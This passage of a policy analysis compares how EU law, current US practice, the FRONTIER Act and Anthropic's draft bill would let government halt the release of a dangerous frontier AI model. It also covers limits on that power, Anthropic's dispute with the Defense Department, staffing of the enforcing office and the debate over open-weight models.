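Suppose an American developer plans to release a very large model on March 15, 2027. On March 1 its testers find that, with safeguards off, the model can break into well-defended company networks without help. The developer believes its filters make the release safe, but its outside evaluator disagrees. The table assumes that the two bills are already law and that their offices are running:

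| | Who could act | How fast | On what evidence | How the developer could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | European Commission | After ten working days' notice, or sooner if urgent | Documents or its own evaluation | EU courts |
| Current US practice | White House or Commerce Department | Within days | No fixed standard | Mostly by negotiating |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | The same day, if urgent | A preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Hearing, then federal court |
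| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | When the judge rules | Enough to persuade the judge of an imminent risk | Federal appeals court |

In the EU, ten working days from March 1 end on March 15, so the ordinary procedure would take the whole two weeks even if the Commission sent its notice on the day of the discovery. The Commission would have to rely on the exception for urgent cases or act after the release. It might also not know about the problem, because a worrying test result is not a serious incident that the developer must report.

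Under current US practice, officials would probably ask the developer to limit the launch. If the developer refused, they could try export controls, which took Fable 5 offline for everyone in June. This approach is fast, but the result would depend heavily on which officials were involved and what they thought of the company.

The FRONTIER Act sets a more predictable timetable. Suppose the evaluator concludes on March 4 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, by March 7. The Secretary gives the developer three days to fix the problem, then issues a provisional order on March 10 that bars public release but allows use by vetted defenders. The developer has until March 20 to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the decision is due by April 19. The provisional order lapses on April 24 unless a final order replaces it, and only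 then can the developer bring an ordinary court challenge.

Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour rule for evaluators, so Commerce would also hear by March 7. It would then have eight days to prepare a case separate from the evaluator's and get a ruling. The developer could argue that a test on a simulated network doesn't show that a billion-dollar attack is coming, and that its filters would stop one. If the judge needed more than eight days, the developer could lawfully release the model.

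The outcome would also depend on how "risk" is interpreted, because neither bill says how likely a disaster has to be. The test result probably justifies an order under both bills if a 5% chance is enough, but probably not if a disaster must be more likely than not. The Secretary would set that threshold first under FRONTIER, and the judge would under Anthropic's draft. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by stating that the required likelihood falls as the possible harm grows.

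### Eight checks on the enforcer

A power that can halt a company's main product within a day needs limits. The table lists eight, and compares how the FRONTIER Act's July text provides them with what happened in the June action against Anthropic:

| Check | FRONTIER Act, July text | Export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | No threshold written for AI models |
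| Written reasons | Required for every order, in full for a final one | The public explanation came from Anthropic |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No fixed end date known; lifted within three weeks |
| Prompt judicial review | Only after a final order | Very limited |
| Reports to legislators | Each order within three days, plus a report every six months | Only general reporting on export controls |
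| Published decisions | Final orders, with redactions | No general duty to publish an order to one company |
| Equal treatment | Indirect, through the ban on arbitrary orders | An order for Anthropic, a request for OpenAI |
| Technical staff | A new office, not yet built | Amazon researchers found the problem |

The government's case for the June action is that it had learned of a way around the safeguards on a model with unusual hacking ability, and waiting for a perfect procedure could have given attackers time to use that workaround. The controls were also temporary, and on paper they restricted only foreign nationals.

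Bullock replies that whether the decision was wise depends on how serious the vulnerability was, but that the process was a problem either way. The government was apparently caught by surprise and used "potentially legally questionable" powers that were not designed for AI, and it gave the company no due process. Bullock adds that many commentators saw the decision as a sudden licensing regime.

No court appears to have ruled on the June controls, and a lawsuit would have been hard to win. The main export-control statute exempts the government's decisions from the law that ordinarily lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are usually harder to prove.

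FRONTIER would close off this route, though not completely. It would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure. But officials could claim they were using export controls for a lesser reason, such as ordinary trade policy, and the court would have to decide whether that was true.

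### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

An earlier dispute did reach the courts. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems.

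The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its technology during a military operation. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public position on AI safety, and sued on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's actions, finding that they were probably arbitrary and probably amounted to illegal retaliation for protected speech.

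In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while the case continued. The court gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology than to Anthropic's financial losses. Both rulings were early and concerned procurement, so neither settles when the government may stop a model's release.

Legislators can still see two limits of court review in this case. The first ruling took 17 days, which is fast for a court but would have been three days too late in the March example. A right to sue also protected Anthropic under one statute but, at least at first, did much less for it under the other. If Congress wants courts to protect developers from retaliation, it should say so in the law that creates the stop power, so that the protection doesn't depend on which statute an official uses.

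Written reasons also help when an official wants to punish a company, because the official has to give some other explanation, which a judge can compare with the evidence and with how the official treated the company's rivals. The FRONTIER Act makes this comparison easier by requiring final orders to be published, but it doesn't require this for provisional orders. That is a significant omission, since provisional orders can last 45 days. A short public notice of each provisional order, with technical details removed, would be enough.

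Equal treatment is hard to write into a rule because no two models are the same. One practical criterion is whether people can already get the same ability elsewhere. If a rival's available model can carry out the same attack, stopping only one company's model greatly helps the rival while improving safety little. The law could require an agency to run the test that prompted an order on the leading competitors' models as well, and to explain any difference in treatment.

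### Enough people to use the power well

All these checks depend on someone in the government understanding the evidence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July text, lists the work the Act gives to a single new office. The office would license and oversee auditors, write rules for their reports, decide what counts as a substantial change to a model, review the Act's thresholds, read incident reports and advise the Secretary on emergency orders.

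An understaffed office might miss a danger, or it might approve a halt because nobody could judge the developer's technical reply within 30 days. An earlier version of the bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Bullock. At $500,000 per person, the figure assumed earlier for auditors, that would pay for 200 people, if the office could find them. Bullock argues that the government should start building this expertise now, because it can't do so in a few days or even months once an emergency begins.

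The government and each large developer could also rehearse a halt once a year, including who receives the order, how long the shutdown takes and which customers lose a service they depend on. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations needs a backup, and it should discover that in a rehearsal rather than a real halt. The results would let officials choose a narrower order, because they would know in advance what each option would disrupt.

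### The objection about open-weight models

Opponents of licensing and liability say the two together would end the release of open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, fix faults and switch it off, but a developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for the copies people download. Opponents therefore argue that no cautious regulator would license such a release and no sensible company would accept liability for it.

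The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a million people download a free model, and one copy in 100,000 takes an action that does $1 million of damage. The developer would owe $10 million and have no income from those users. A company selling access to the same number of people could cover the cost by charging each of them $10 more.

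Losing open-weight models would matter because researchers use them to study how models work, small companies adapt them cheaply, and users who distrust the large developers can run them privately. Open-weight models also limit the power of any official or company that controls access to the best models.

The objection is much weaker for small models, because the main proposals cover only the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, about 25 times the compute used to train the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Legislators could also end a developer's liability once someone else substantially modifies the model, or limit it to faults the developer could have found by testing. Either change would leave some victims uncompensated unless whoever ran or modified the model could pay.

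For the most capable models, the objection is largely right. A licensing body would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, and a model rated Critical for hacking would be very unlikely to pass. The kill switch bill doesn't mention open weights, but it might have the same effect, because a developer can't build a switch for copies it doesn't control. The agency writing the rules would have to say whether the duty covers those copies.

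Supporters of licensing can answer that a check before release matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. An emergency order under FRONTIER binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them, but not a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. Instead of licensing every advanced model, a legislature could therefore require approval only for publishing the weights of models above the threshold, and rely on emergency orders for models that stay on their developers' computers. American law would still do little about weights that a foreign developer publishes abroad.
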